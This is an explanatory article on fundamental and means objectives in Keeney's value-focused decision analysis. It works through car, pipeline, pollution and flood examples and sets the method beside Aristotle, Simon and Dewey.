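# Fundamental and means objectives in value-focused decision analysis

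## Objectives, alternatives and value-focused thinking

In decision analysis, a fundamental objective is a basic reason for caring about a decision, and a means objective matters only because it helps achieve another objective. For a household choosing a car, avoiding injuries may be a fundamental objective, and good brakes a means objective because they help prevent injuries. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst at Duke University, made the distinction part of a method he called value-focused thinking, which he set out in the book *Value-Focused Thinking* (Keeney, 1992). Researchers who study risks from AI work with two related ideas. A proxy objective is one that designers give a system in place of what they want, and an instrumental subgoal is one that an agent adopts because it helps achieve the agent's other goals.

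Decision analysis is a set of methods for breaking a hard choice into parts, judging each part separately and combining the judgments. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) divides the work into four steps: structure the problem, quantify the uncertainties, quantify the decision maker's preferences, and evaluate the alternatives. Most of the field's vocabulary belongs to the first and third steps, and the example of the household with the car requires nearly all of it.

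### The parts of a decision

The household's old car keeps breaking down, and three replacements are for sale nearby: a small hatchback, a sedan and a large SUV. Buying each one is an alternative, a course of action the household could take. The decision context is the set of alternatives available in a given decision, and it depends on how the household frames the question. If the household asks which of these three cars to buy, it has three alternatives. If it asks how to get around for the next five years, it could also repair the old car, join a car-sharing scheme, or buy a bus pass and a bicycle.

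A badly drawn decision context can do damage. Keeney (2021) describes a company whose expensive, profitable new product lost sales in a recession. Market research pointed to the price, and the division manager concluded that the company had to make the product more cheaply. Sales steadied for six months. Then the remaining customers, who had never much minded the price, left because the quality had dropped, and within a year sales were too low to keep up production. Keeney argues that the manager should have asked how to make the product more profitable, which would have allowed for advertising, better quality or even a higher price. It is uncertain whether any of these would have worked, but the manager's wording ruled them out before anyone had compared them with cheaper production.

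The consequence of an alternative is what happens if the household chooses it, described in terms of everything the household cares about. Keeney calls anything a person cares about in a decision a value. He advises people to write down their values in whatever words come to mind, then turn each one into an objective, a statement of something the decision maker hopes to achieve, written as a verb and an object. "Safety" becomes "minimize serious injuries to people in the car," "money" becomes "minimize the cost of owning the car," and "comfort" becomes "maximize comfort on long drives."

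An objective has a direction but no cutoff, unlike a constraint such as "spend less than $25,000." Keeney is wary of constraints because people tend to reject an alternative that easily meets four of their five constraints and just misses the fifth, even though it may be much better than one that barely meets all five.

An attribute is a measure of how far an objective is achieved. The household could measure cost in dollars over five years, and injuries by the chance, over the same five years, that somebody in the car is seriously injured. Comfort has no natural unit, so the household has to construct a scale, say from 0 to 10, and write down what the numbers mean. If it cannot estimate the chance of injury, it may use a crash-test rating instead, which is a proxy attribute because it measures the objective indirectly.

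In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney considers the objective "minimize the loss of life." If an analyst counts deaths, preventing the death of a ten-year-old is worth the same as preventing the death of an eighty-year-old. If the analyst counts expected years of life lost, the figures are 66 and 6, so the child's death counts eleven times as much. Both attributes fit the objective as worded, so an analyst who picks one makes a moral judgment, possibly without noticing.

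### The value model and its weights

None of the three cars is best on everything. To compare them the household needs a value model, a function that combines levels of achievement on several objectives into one score or utility. The simplest kind is additive:

u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the level an alternative reaches on the first attribute, such as a cost of $22,000. The function u₁ converts that level into a score from 0 for the worst level in the range considered to 1 for the best. The weight w₁ sets how much the first score contributes to the total, and the weights add up to 1.

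A weight expresses how much a stated change on one objective is worth compared with a stated change on another. The weights cause the most trouble, because people tend to read them as a ranking of what matters in life. Suppose that among the cars the household might buy, the five-year cost runs from $20,000 to $30,000, the chance of a serious injury from 4 to 8 in 1,000, and comfort from 0 to 10, and that scores rise in a straight line from the worst level to the best. The household would pay up to $8,000 to reduce the chance of injury from 8 to 4 in 1,000, and up to $2,000 to move from the least comfortable car to the most comfortable. The full cost range is $10,000, so the injury weight must be 0.8 of the cost weight and the comfort weight 0.2 of it. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.5 for cost, 0.4 for injuries and 0.1 for comfort.

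| Car | Five-year cost | Chance of serious injury | Comfort | Score u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatchback | $22,000 | 7 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Sedan | $26,000 | 4 in 1,000 | 6 | 0.66 |
| SUV | $29,000 | 5 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.45 |

The hatchback's score, for example, is 0.5 × 0.8 for cost, plus 0.4 × 0.25 for injuries, plus 0.1 × 0.5 for comfort, which totals 0.55, and the sedan's score is the highest.

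If the household now drops every car with an injury chance above 5 in 1,000, the remaining range, from 4 to 5, is a quarter as wide as before. Reducing the chance from 5 to 4 in 1,000 is worth $2,000, and the weights become roughly 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. The injury weight has fallen by almost two thirds, even though the household cares about injuries as much as it did before.

Keeney holds in *Value-Focused Thinking* that it is meaningless to call minimizing casualties five times as important as minimizing costs, but meaningful to say that saving five million dollars is as desirable as preventing one casualty. In *Value-Focused Thinking: The Foundation for Decision Quality*, a column for oil and gas engineers, he asks whether it is worth $30 million to cut the yearly chance that an offshore platform fails from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. This is the same kind of tradeoff, and the question has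 an answer even though an engineer may find it hard to give one.

When the consequences are uncertain, the decision maker calculates the expected value of u for each alternative and prefers the one with the highest. Two coin-flip gambles can test whether the additive form is suitable. In the first, heads gives the household the cheapest and most comfortable car, and tails gives it the most expensive and least comfortable. In the second, heads gives it the cheapest and least comfortable car, and tails gives it the most expensive and most comfortable. Injury risk is the same throughout. Each cost and each level of comfort has the same probability in both gambles, so an additive model must score the gambles equally. A household that strongly prefers one of them needs a different model.

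In his 1975 survey Keeney gave two conditions that narrow the choice of model when there are three or more attributes. The first is that the household's tradeoffs between one attribute, say cost, and each of the others do not depend on the levels at which the remaining attributes stand. The second is that its preferences among gambles on cost alone do not depend on those levels either. If both hold, the utility function is either additive or multiplicative, the multiplicative form being

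1 + ku = (1 + kw₁u₁)(1 + kw₂u₂)…(1 + kwₙuₙ)

where k is a constant that captures how the attributes interact. If the weights as the household first assesses them, before any rescaling, add up to 1, the form is additive. Keeney thought that these two forms were the practical ones for problems with four or more attributes. A common reason for the additive form to fail is that somebody has put a means objective into the model next to the objective it serves.

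### From measuring preferences to finding objectives

These methods are older than value-focused thinking. In *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Raiffa (1969) described a hierarchical procedure for generating a list of attributes and tried it on medical treatment and on transportation in the U.S. Northeast Corridor. At about that time Raiffa, then at Harvard, began a book with Keeney, then at MIT. They finished it at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, where it circulated as a manuscript titled *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975). Wiley published it in 1976 as *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

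The standard approach before Keeney and Raiffa was to pick a single objective, such as monetary return, and maximize it. They generalized the theory to several conflicting objectives and showed how a decision maker could work out the tradeoffs among them. They also discussed proxy attributes, and *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987) credits them with arguing that preferences over such measures are complicated to assess.

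Early applications were often small. For his doctoral dissertation, Keeney assessed the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. He used two attributes, the percentage of requested blood that was not in stock and the percentage of stocked blood that expired. The objectives were obvious, since anyone running a blood bank wants to avoid both shortage and waste. The difficult part was expressing the nurse's tradeoff between them as a function, and in the 1975 survey Keeney called quantifying preferences the weakest of the four steps.

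By 1992 Keeney had turned to an earlier stage of the process. In the preface to *Value-Focused Thinking*, he complains that books on decision making explain how to evaluate alternatives with a given objective function, but not how to arrive at the objectives behind it or where the alternatives and the decision problem itself come from. Objectives are easier to identify for a blood bank than for a large organization, which may never have written down what it is trying to achieve. In the same year, Keeney and Timothy McDaniels published *Value-Focused Thinking about Strategic Decisions at BC Hydro*, on a Canadian power utility. They drew strategic objectives from three people, arranged the objectives in a hierarchy, chose attributes and elicited a utility function, which senior planners then used as a guide.

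### The case against starting with alternatives

Keeney calls the usual way of making decisions alternative-focused thinking. When a problem arises, people list the solutions that come to mind, and only then ask what would make one better than another. In his 1994 article in the MIT Sloan Management Review, *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, he criticizes this approach as reactive, because circumstances or other people determine which decisions a person faces, and backward, because values are the only reason to care which alternative one picks. Keeney (1996), writing in the European Journal of Operational Research, similarly argues that alternatives are relevant only because they are means to achieve values.

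Value-focused thinking reverses the order. The household first writes down what it cares about, states it as objectives, and then uses the objectives to look for alternatives, first one objective at a time and then in combinations. If it asks only how to reduce injuries, it might think of a driving course or fewer trips at night, and if it asks only about cost, it might think of car-sharing. It would not find these options by comparing the cars on the dealer's lot. The household can also look for what Keeney calls a decision opportunity, a decision it chooses to make before circumstances force one on it, such as whether to replace the car while the old one still has some resale value. The 1994 article gives a public example, air pollution standards. The people who drew up alternative standards usually concentrated on parts per million of various pollutants. Keeney argues that if they had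 asked those affected what they valued, they would have heard about health, visibility and jobs.

Keeney and a colleague asked more than 200 students at a German university to list, unaided, ways of getting more out of an upcoming internship, and then showed them a master list of 31. On average, the students had thought of 6.66 ways themselves and picked another 11.27 from the master list as personally useful. Only 44 percent had thought of the alternative they later ranked first. This is good evidence that people stop searching too early, though it doesn't show that starting from objectives would fix this.

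After the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001, Keeney ran a workshop on evacuating large buildings. About thirty specialists first listed every alternative they could think of, which came to 221. They then wrote down their objectives, which Keeney and two colleagues reduced overnight to nineteen. Using this list, the specialists produced 179 more alternatives. Small groups rated 37 of these, and some of the most useful and feasible were new to people who had spent their careers on the subject. This suggests that listing objectives may help people think of good alternatives, but everyone went through the same steps, so it is unclear how many of the 179 they would have produced in a second day of ordinary brainstorming.

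The main objection to Keeney's order is that people often do not know what they want until they have seen what they can get. Corner, Buchanan and Henig, in *A Dynamic Model For Structuring Decision Problems*, report that Wright and Goodwin raised this objection to value-focused thinking, arguing that early in a decision, values are not yet formed well enough to guide it. Corner and colleagues give the example of a car buyer who at first wants quick acceleration and a reasonable price. On a test drive, the small cars feel tinny and the buyer thinks about all the sport utility vehicles on the highway, so safety becomes an objective. Looking at safer cars then brings up roominess and resale value. In their model, criteria and alternatives generate each other, and it hardly matters which comes first.

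Keeney agrees with much of this. In his 1994 article, he accepts that going back and forth between values and alternatives is useful, and one of his techniques for drawing out values is to have people imagine a perfect alternative and a terrible one and say what is good or bad about each. But he insists that alternatives serve at that stage to reveal values, before anyone starts choosing among them. A buyer who discovers on a test drive that safety matters should search again with safety on the list of objectives, and Corner and colleagues would give the same advice. They cite two large studies by Nutt of managers' real decisions, in which the processes closest to this back-and-forth were the most successful. However, managers used these processes least in both studies, and those who did use them may have had more time or skill, which could also explain their success.

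## What makes an objective fundamental or a means

A car buyer who lists safety as an objective may also list good brakes, side airbags and a high crash-test rating. These all look alike on the list, so the buyer has to sort them before using the list to compare cars.

In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney defines a fundamental objective as "an essential reason for interest in the decision situation," and a means objective by its effect on a more fundamental one. Both definitions refer to a particular decision and don't depend on what the decision maker cares about most in life, although Keeney sometimes writes as if they did.

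### Keeney's pipeline

In *Value-Focused Thinking: The Foundation for Decision Quality*, a column for oil and gas engineers, Keeney applies the distinction to a planned oil pipeline. The company wants its crews to follow authorized safety procedures because that helps ensure quality construction. It wants quality construction because a well-built pipeline has fewer accidents, and it wants fewer accidents because accidents kill people and damage the environment. The company needs no further reason to care about deaths or environmental damage, so "minimize loss of life" and "avoid environmental damage" are fundamental objectives. The other three are means objectives.

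The chain also branches. Accidents stop the flow of oil, so avoiding them helps to "maximize uptime of the pipeline," which Keeney calls a means of lowering repair costs and raising revenue. He counts costs and revenue as fundamental too. A means-ends network can show this branching because any objective can have several arrows coming in and several going out.

Each arrow is a claim about cause and effect, and it can be wrong. For example, a safety procedure that only requires filling in forms may not improve the welds. Keeney's arrow from uptime to repair costs looks doubtful, since running a pipeline for more days does not make it cheaper to repair. More likely, accidents separately raise repair costs and reduce uptime. An engineer could check this against maintenance records without asking anyone about their values.

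### Parts and causes

One objective can also be part of another. Keeney suggests dividing the pipeline's health and safety effects by whether they fall on workers or the public, whether they occur during construction or operation, and whether they involve injury, illness or death. This gives twelve combinations, such as deaths among workers during construction. Avoiding these deaths is part of what the company means by health and safety, not a cause of it. If the broad objective is fundamental, so are all twelve parts. They belong in an objectives hierarchy, a tree that breaks each fundamental objective into its parts.

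One can tell the two relations apart by asking whether the broader objective could improve while the narrower ones stayed the same. Health and safety cannot improve unless at least one of its twelve parts does. But deaths can fall without any change in construction quality, for instance if the company moves the route away from houses. Errors in the two relations also need different corrections. The company needs better facts to fix a wrong arrow in the network, but if the hierarchy leaves out illness among workers, somebody has to say that illness matters.

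A large law can easily mix fundamental and means objectives. In *Rationality Criteria for Complex Goal Systems*, Doorn, Edvardsson Björnberg and Hansson (2026) examine the European Union's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, which aims at "good status" for Europe's waters. A river's overall status is the poorer of its ecological status and its chemical status, so both are parts of the goal. Ecological status covers the plants and animals in the river, the condition of its water, and its physical shape, such as how much it meanders and how steep its banks are.

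The directive lists a river's shape alongside its biology, but shape also largely determines which organisms can live there. Shape counts only when officials decide whether a river belongs in the top class, so a river with all the right fish but altered banks cannot reach that class. If people care about the banks only for the sake of the fish, the river misses the top class because it falls short on a means objective. But if people also value a natural-looking river for its own sake, its appearance is also a fundamental objective.

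Doorn and colleagues use the directive to criticize Keeney. They read him as saying that the parts of a large goal are only means to it, and they object that subgoals in a system like this one are not purely instrumental. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing being part of a goal with helping to cause it, because in Keeney's scheme the parts of a fundamental objective are also fundamental. Their other point, that setting subgoals can involve deciding who bears the cost, is harder to dismiss. Suppose a water authority decides that farms must cut their nitrogen pollution by 30 percent and factories by 10 percent. The two numbers look technical, but the goal of clean rivers does not determine how the cuts are divided.

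An authority that followed Keeney would list the costs to farmers and to industry as fundamental objectives and compare several ways of dividing the burden. That deals with the problem for whoever sets the subgoals, but a regional office that receives only its own numerical subgoal cannot tell what values went into it.

### Why the status depends on the decision

Carbon monoxide, a gas in engine exhaust, reduces the blood's ability to carry oxygen. Keeney describes four objectives that the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency might adopt: minimizing the gas's emissions, its concentrations in the air, the population's exposure to it, or its effects on health. Each of the first three is a means to the next, and an agency could treat any of the four as fundamental in some decision. The alternatives in this table are illustrations.

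| Objective | Alternatives it brings into consideration |
|---|---|
| Minimize emissions | Cleaner engines, less driving |
| Minimize concentrations | All of the above, plus ventilating tunnels and spreading traffic over more hours |
| Minimize exposure | All of the above, plus keeping schools and playgrounds away from busy roads |
| Minimize health effects | All of the above, plus finding and treating people with heart disease, who are especially sensitive to the gas |

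Each broader objective requires a broader set of alternatives. Keeney uses two conditions to match objectives with alternatives. An objective is essential if the alternatives under consideration affect it and it captures a basic reason for caring about the choice. It is controllable if the decision context includes all the ways the decision maker could influence it.

Leaving aside the part about reasons, sets make the relation easier to see. Let A be the decision context, and let I(O) be the set of all actions open to the decision maker that would influence objective O. Then

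essential: A ⊆ I(O)

controllable: I(O) ⊆ A

and an objective that meets both conditions has A = I(O). Suppose the agency considers only emission controls but adopts the health objective. Every alternative influences health, so the objective is essential. It isn't controllable, because the agency has left out screening and treatment, which might protect more people for the same money. Now suppose the agency considers every measure in the table but adopts the emissions objective. The objective is controllable but no longer essential. Treating heart patients would get no credit at all, since it leaves emissions unchanged.

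Exact equality is unrealistic in practice, because almost any public policy affects health to some extent. Wildlife managers use a looser rule. *A road map for designing and implementing a biological monitoring program* takes it from Gregory and colleagues, who recommend the broadest objective that the alternatives directly influence and the decision maker controls. Preventing the extinction of an endangered bird could be such an objective, with higher reproductive success as a means to it. *Identifying fundamental goals of childbirth care for women with higher body weight*, a study of Swiss maternity care, similarly treats the ends that are important in the specific decision context as fundamental.

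The two conditions can conflict when the law limits what a decision maker may do. Keeney, Sarin and Winkler (1984) built a risk model for choosing among carbon monoxide standards, which traced the effects of the gas from its level in the air through human exposure and the body's responses to adverse health effects. The alternatives were all standards, so by a strict reading the health objective was not controllable. Choosing it still seems right, because an agency that judged standards by concentrations alone would value a reduction beside an empty highway as much as the same reduction beside a school. An objective that is too narrow leaves out the harm that made the agency act, although one that is somewhat too broad may lead the agency to blame its standards for failures that only doctors could have prevented.

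### Strategic objectives

Strategic objectives are the objectives that match a decision maker's widest possible context, which contains everything they could ever do. For an organization, these are what it wants to achieve by being in business. Keeney expects them to stay fairly stable over the years, and he recommends writing them down so that employees can make smaller decisions in line with them. He made an early attempt at this seventeen years before the book, in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975). He arranged the objectives of Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an engineering firm, in a hierarchy and then assessed a utility function with ten attributes for members of the firm.

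Strategic objectives are poor guides to any single choice. A household may want above all to live well, and the car it buys will have some effect on that, but so will its jobs, its friends and where it lives, which are outside the choice of a car. "Live well" is therefore essential to that choice but not controllable within it. "Minimize serious injuries to people in the car" comes closer to being both essential and controllable, although the household wants fewer injuries partly because injuries make it hard to live well. An objective that is fundamental in one decision is often a means to a strategic objective.

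The same link helps analysts who work for organizations. *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions* (Franco and Montibeller, 2010) recommends that once an analyst and a client agree on the problem, they use Keeney's decision frame to connect the organization's strategic objectives with the decision's fundamental objectives and its alternatives.

### The other seven properties

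Keeney says a set of fundamental objectives should have nine properties. Two of them, being essential and being controllable, tie the objectives to the decision context. The other seven mostly concern whether people can use the set to compare alternatives.

| Property | What it requires | How a pipeline company's list might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The objectives cover every consequence that matters in the decision | The list omits disruption to communities along the route |
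| Measurable | Each objective is precise enough to say how far an alternative achieves it | The list includes "respect nature," and nobody can say which route does so better |
| Operational | The company can collect the information with the time and money it has | Comparing two routes would take a ten-year study of every stream |
| Decomposable | People can judge one objective without fixing the levels of the others | Nobody can value new jobs in a region without knowing how many homes the pipeline will displace there |
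| Nonredundant | No consequence counts twice | The list includes both accidents and the deaths they cause |
| Concise | The list has no more objectives than the comparison needs | Forty villages with the same concerns each get a separate objective |
| Understandable | The people involved know what each objective means | Only a biologist can interpret an objective about stream invertebrates |

Completeness and conciseness conflict. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues describe how hierarchies for environmental decisions grow. Ecologists and engineers may want all of their many indicators included, and stakeholders add objectives that favor the alternative they already prefer. Analysts sometimes accept such additions to show that they have listened. A long list distracts people from the objectives that matter most, but merging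 objectives can hide differences between alternatives. Marttunen and colleagues find no clear criterion for where to stop. They allow that an objective that makes no technical difference can be worth keeping to show the people who raised it that it was considered.

Nonredundancy is also easy to misapply. Doorn and colleagues reject the requirement that goals never overlap. In their example, one goal for a lake is water safe enough to be a source of drinking water, and another is water that does not poison aquatic animals. Both goals require low concentrations of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. But human illness and fish deaths are separate consequences, so a value model that includes both does not double-count, and Keeney's condition permits it.

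A real overlap can be harder to spot. Franco and Montibeller show a tree of objectives for locating an industrial plant in Brazil. Logistic costs are on one branch, and access to logistic services, such as warehouses, is among the benefits of a site. If the client wants warehouses nearby only because they lower logistic costs, the tree counts the same saving twice. If nearby warehouses also mean faster deliveries, the second objective covers a separate benefit, and "shorten delivery times" would have been a better name for it.

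Later authors shortened Keeney's list and dropped controllability. Marttunen and colleagues, drawing on several textbooks, give six properties: completeness, conciseness, nonredundancy, understandability, measurability and preferential independence (which is close to Keeney's decomposability). The Swiss maternity study uses the same six. Franco and Montibeller keep the word "essential," but use it to mean that the objectives cover everything essential to the organization, which is closer to completeness. Under the six properties alone, an agency that can regulate only car exhaust could adopt an objective as broad as reducing deaths from every cause, even though most ways of reducing deaths lie outside its decision.

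### Is a fundamental objective an end in itself?

In the pipeline column, Keeney describes a fundamental objective as something important "in and of itself, such as life and health." But he also counts costs and revenue as fundamental, and hardly anyone wants revenue in and of itself. The opening example of *Value-Focused Thinking* raises the same difficulty. John, a student about to graduate, plans to work for a few years before business school. Keeney has him judge possible jobs by four groups of objectives, one of which is to improve his chances of admission to the best schools. John presumably wants admission for the career it will give him.

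Aristotle set a higher standard in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where the highest end is something people never choose for the sake of anything else. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding serves the art of war. If people wanted everything for the sake of something else, he argues, the chain would never end and desire would be empty, so they must want something for its own sake. In his view, people choose wealth and flutes only for the sake of other things. They choose honor, pleasure and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness, which they choose only for itself.

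Keeney also needs the chain of means and ends to stop, but he lets it stop much earlier and at several objectives at once. A bridle-maker choosing between two kinds of leather can treat "maximize the strength of the bridle" as fundamental without a theory of war or happiness. Even strategic objectives do not have to serve one supreme end, and an organization can have ten of them and trade one off against another.

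Honor and pleasure are harder to sort, because people want them both for their own sake and as means to something else. The same is true of "provide jobs in specific regions," an objective in the pipeline example. Residents may want the jobs for the wages and also because they think a town where people work is a better place to live. Doorn and colleagues conclude from such cases that there is no clear boundary between means and ends, which is surely right as a description of what people want. An analyst can still separate the reasons by counting wages under household income and using the jobs objective only for what residents value in the work itself, but residents will then have to make a distinction they may never have made before.

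In a 1974 lecture on Aristotle, the philosopher J. L. Ackrill pointed out that "for the sake of" can mean two things. A golfer buys a club in order to play golf (the means-ends relation), but putting is part of playing golf (the inclusion relation). On Ackrill's reading, pleasure and virtue are for the sake of happiness as putting is for the sake of golf, which explains how people can also want them for themselves. Someone can therefore accept Aristotle's hierarchy without treating everything below happiness as a mere means.

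The phrase "in and of itself" has a further ambiguity. In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects to contrasting intrinsic value with instrumental value because, she argues, this mixes two distinctions. The first is between final and instrumental value, which depends on whether somebody values a thing as an end or as a means. The second is between intrinsic and extrinsic value, which depends on whether the thing has its value in itself or gets it from another source. In one of her examples, the owner of a beautifully enameled frying pan may value it partly for its own sake, but only on the condition that it is useful for cooking. The pan then has final value that depends on something outside it.

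Decision analysts don't need to settle where value comes from. One resident may believe a river would be valuable even if humans had never existed. Another may think it matters only because people have come to love it, and still want to protect it as an end. Both can list "avoid environmental damage" as a fundamental objective, and they may agree on how much money the company should spend to avoid a spill.

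Profit does not even need final value. Suppose the owners of the pipeline company want profit only for the income it gives them, and that their income depends on profit alone:

income = g(profit)

where g rises whenever profit rises. The route with the highest profit then also gives the owners the highest income, and an analyst who replaced one objective with the other would get the same ranking. If profits are uncertain, the utility function for profit must reflect the shape of g, since a large loss may hurt the owners more than an equally large gain helps them. With that adjustment profit can serve as a fundamental objective, even though nobody values it for its own sake. It cannot do so on its own if the route affects the owners in some other way as well, for example by making them personally liable for spills. They would then have reasons to prefer one route to another that profit fails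 to capture.

An objective can be fundamental to a decision without being valued for its own sake. It qualifies if it is a basic reason to care how the decision turns out and if considering the further ends it serves would not change how the alternatives compare. People can therefore use the method even if they disagree about ultimate values or have never thought about them. An objective that is fundamental in one decision may be a means in another, so it has to be classified again for each decision.

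### Chains in organizations

Herbert Simon described means-ends chains long before Keeney. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he gives the example of a fire department, whose purpose is to reduce losses from fire. It does this by preventing fires and putting them out. A city may therefore set up a prevention bureau and a firefighting force, and the members of each take one of these means as their own goal. Simon observed that any element in such a chain can be a means to the values above it and an end for the actions below it.

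Keeney also uses the decision context to determine where to stop in the chain from means to ends. A fire chief deciding where to build a station should consider losses from fire. For a captain choosing a hose, "put out the fire quickly" is usually a sufficient objective. But in a library, a heavy hose may put out the fire quickly and ruin more books than the flames would have, so the captain has to move up the chain and consider losses too.

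Simon doubted that real organizations have one connected chain from daily work to final purpose. The links are often obscure, and the purposes at the top may be incomplete or contradict one another. A map that Franco and Montibeller drew for a professional training company shows some of this difficulty. Some of its links are clear. For instance, renewing the firm's profiling instrument should help persuade its partners to sign license agreements. But the map also includes the partners' fear of a hidden global agenda and the fact that their recent messages have upset the chief executive. These worries affect what the company can do, but it is not obvious which objectives they belong to.

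Simon also thought that describing choices in terms of means and ends could be misleading. People often cannot state an end completely until they know what else they might achieve instead, and the means they choose usually have effects beyond the intended end. He preferred to compare alternatives by all of their consequences. Keeney's value model does roughly that, while the network of means shows how the consequences come about.

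### Dewey's objection

The philosopher John Dewey went further and argued that people cannot settle the worth of an end before they consider the means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he borrows a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb, in which villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They enjoy it so much that they keep burning down houses to get more. Dewey thinks the story is absurd because the villagers value the pork without regard to what it takes to get it.

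He argues that people form an end because something in their situation is troubling or lacking. The end is a plan for dealing with it, so they should judge the plan by how well it would work and what they would have to give up for it. Once they achieve the end, the result helps determine what happens next and may cause new trouble. He concludes that every end is also a means to something later and can always be judged again.

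Keeney's method can easily account for the harm of burning down houses to roast pork. The villagers would list "minimize damage to homes" alongside "maximize the supply of roast pork," and arson would score badly. They could also look for better alternatives, such as an oven. Dewey's point about the harm a means can do is therefore a reason to have a complete set of objectives, and it does not undermine the distinction between means and ends.

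The claim that people revise their ends in light of the means is harder to answer. In the MIT Sloan Management Review, Keeney advises going back and forth between values and alternatives while putting "values first". This advice deals with cases where people discover what they wanted all along by considering an alternative. But Dewey claims that they may not have wanted anything definite until they began to compare the means.

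Behavioral research gives Dewey some support. Franco and Montibeller report findings that people construct their values while an analyst questions them, and that the result depends on the procedure. Breaking down an overall objective may produce a differently shaped tree of objectives than starting from the alternatives and grouping the features that distinguish them. If people carried a finished set of objectives in their heads, the order of the questions should matter less. But this evidence is weaker than it may seem, because trees of different shapes can still lead to the same best alternative.

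The water directive is a harder case. It describes a river in the best condition as one in the state normal for its type "under undisturbed conditions." But Doorn and colleagues point out that people have built dams, bridges and canals on European waters for millennia, and that conservationists want to keep some of the effects. Meadows and ditch banks, for example, support plants and animals that developed there over centuries of farming. An official who took the objective literally would have to remove them.

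Dewey would say that people who notice this revise their end once they see what achieving it involves. Keeney could reply that they always wanted varied wildlife, valued undisturbed rivers only as a means to it, and have now discovered that the means is unreliable. Both accounts fit what the conservationists do, and it is hard to think of an observation that would decide between them.

In practice, Keeney and Dewey differ over what happens after the choice. Keeney's back-and-forth takes place mainly before it, while people are still working out their objectives and looking for alternatives. He also advises reviewing strategic objectives from time to time, though he expects them to change rarely. That answers Dewey well enough for a household, which can reconsider safety and comfort when it replaces the car. It is less adequate for a law adopted in 2000 with a deadline in 2027, because officials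 learn what the law's objectives require only by trying to achieve them. They therefore need a regular occasion to reconsider the objectives as well as the measures.

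## How means are traced back to ends

An analyst traces means back to ends by starting from what people say they want and repeatedly asking why they want it. Keeney illustrates his procedure with the example of a government deciding how to prepare for and respond to floods.

### Making the list

Each person involved first makes their own list of anything they hope the decision will achieve. Keeney works with individuals because somebody has to think of an objective before a group can adopt it. Entries can be rough at this stage, such as "evacuation" or "my mother's house". Most people finish within ten minutes and leave out many objectives, so he challenges them to double their lists.

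Keeney then asks people to imagine very good and very bad alternatives. A resident who pictures a month on a camp bed in a sports hall may realize that she cares how soon people can go home, which she had not written down. He also has them imagine good and bad scenarios. He asks about goals and constraints without defining either word, because any answer may point to a value.

The analyst next turns each value into an objective with a verb and an object. This is often routine, but some values are ambiguous. "Do not harm the fish" could mean minimizing damage to their habitat, not affecting their reproduction, or not killing any. A plan that releases muddy water from a reservoir for one day might kill many fish but leave the habitat intact, so the person who mentioned the fish has to say which she meant.

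When several people have made lists, the analyst merges them and removes duplicates. In a decision about public safety, "save lives," "avoid fatalities" and "protect citizens" probably all mean "minimize loss of life," but whoever wrote "protect citizens" may also have been thinking of injuries, so the analyst should check. The analyst then groups objectives that address the same concern. Keeney estimates that the first pass places 50 to 80 percent of them, and the rest are easier to group because fewer remain. The flood list is grouped into categories such as loss of life, health effects, environmental effects, property damage, citizens' response, the integrity of flood control systems, emergency resources and communication.

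Some items turn out not to be objectives for this decision at all. Keeney gives three examples from the flood list:

- "Collect the relevant data" concerns what analysis to do.
- "Involve people affected by flooding" concerns who should take part in the decision.
- "Build heliports near areas where severe flooding may occur" is an alternative.

All three are useful ideas, and the analyst keeps them for later. In *Objectives Step of PrOACT*, slides for a university course on managing natural resources, Thompson calls items like the second one process objectives because they concern how people make the decision. Thompson also separates objectives from targets. "Create 1,000 jobs" is a target, and the objective behind it is "maximize employment."

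A single concern can have a process part and a fundamental part. One of Thompson's examples is a U.S. Bureau of Reclamation decision about removing trout from a river to protect a native fish. "Be respectful of tribal values and rituals" is a process objective, but "minimize taking of life" belongs with the fundamental objectives used to compare the alternatives, since some ways of removing trout kill more fish than others. An agency that consulted the tribes respectfully but ignored the killing would address only the process part of the concern.

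### Asking why

The analyst now asks why each remaining objective is important. The answer usually names another objective, and the analyst asks again. Suppose someone worries about water running off farmland into lakes. The runoff matters to her because it carries fertilizer chemicals, and the chemicals matter because they pollute the lakes. When asked why pollution matters, she mentions good drinking water, people's health and the fish. Clean drinking water is partly a means to health, so the analyst needs to keep asking.

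While people are still listing values, Keeney uses the question to bring out objectives that nobody has mentioned, as in the runoff example. Once the list is complete, he uses it to establish which objectives are means to which others.

He stops when the answer is that the objective is one of the basic reasons for caring about this decision. Thompson and Colvin (2025), in *Objectives*, the slides for a workshop on fish and wildlife decisions, tell participants to stop when the answer is "just because" or "inherent value." Taken literally, their rule is too strict, because people need not value a fundamental objective for its own sake. In the trout decision, for instance, Thompson counts "minimize cost" as fundamental.

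People may also stop asking why too early, since a means they have worked on for years can come to feel important in itself. An engineer who has maintained levees for decades may answer "it just does" when an analyst asks why it matters that the levees hold. The analyst can then ask whether she would mind if a levee failed without harming anyone or anything. If she would not, keeping the levees intact is a means.

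Thompson and Colvin use an exercise about ballast water, which ships carry for stability and which can bring invasive species into a lake. Participants have to identify which of three objectives is fundamental: minimize the dumping of ballast water, minimize introductions of invasive species, or maximize native species. The first is a means to the second, and the second is a means to the third, which is the fundamental objective. An agency that aimed only to reduce dumping would never consider species that arrive on the hulls of small boats, and even if it aimed to prevent all introductions, it would have no reason to restore the spawning grounds of native fish.

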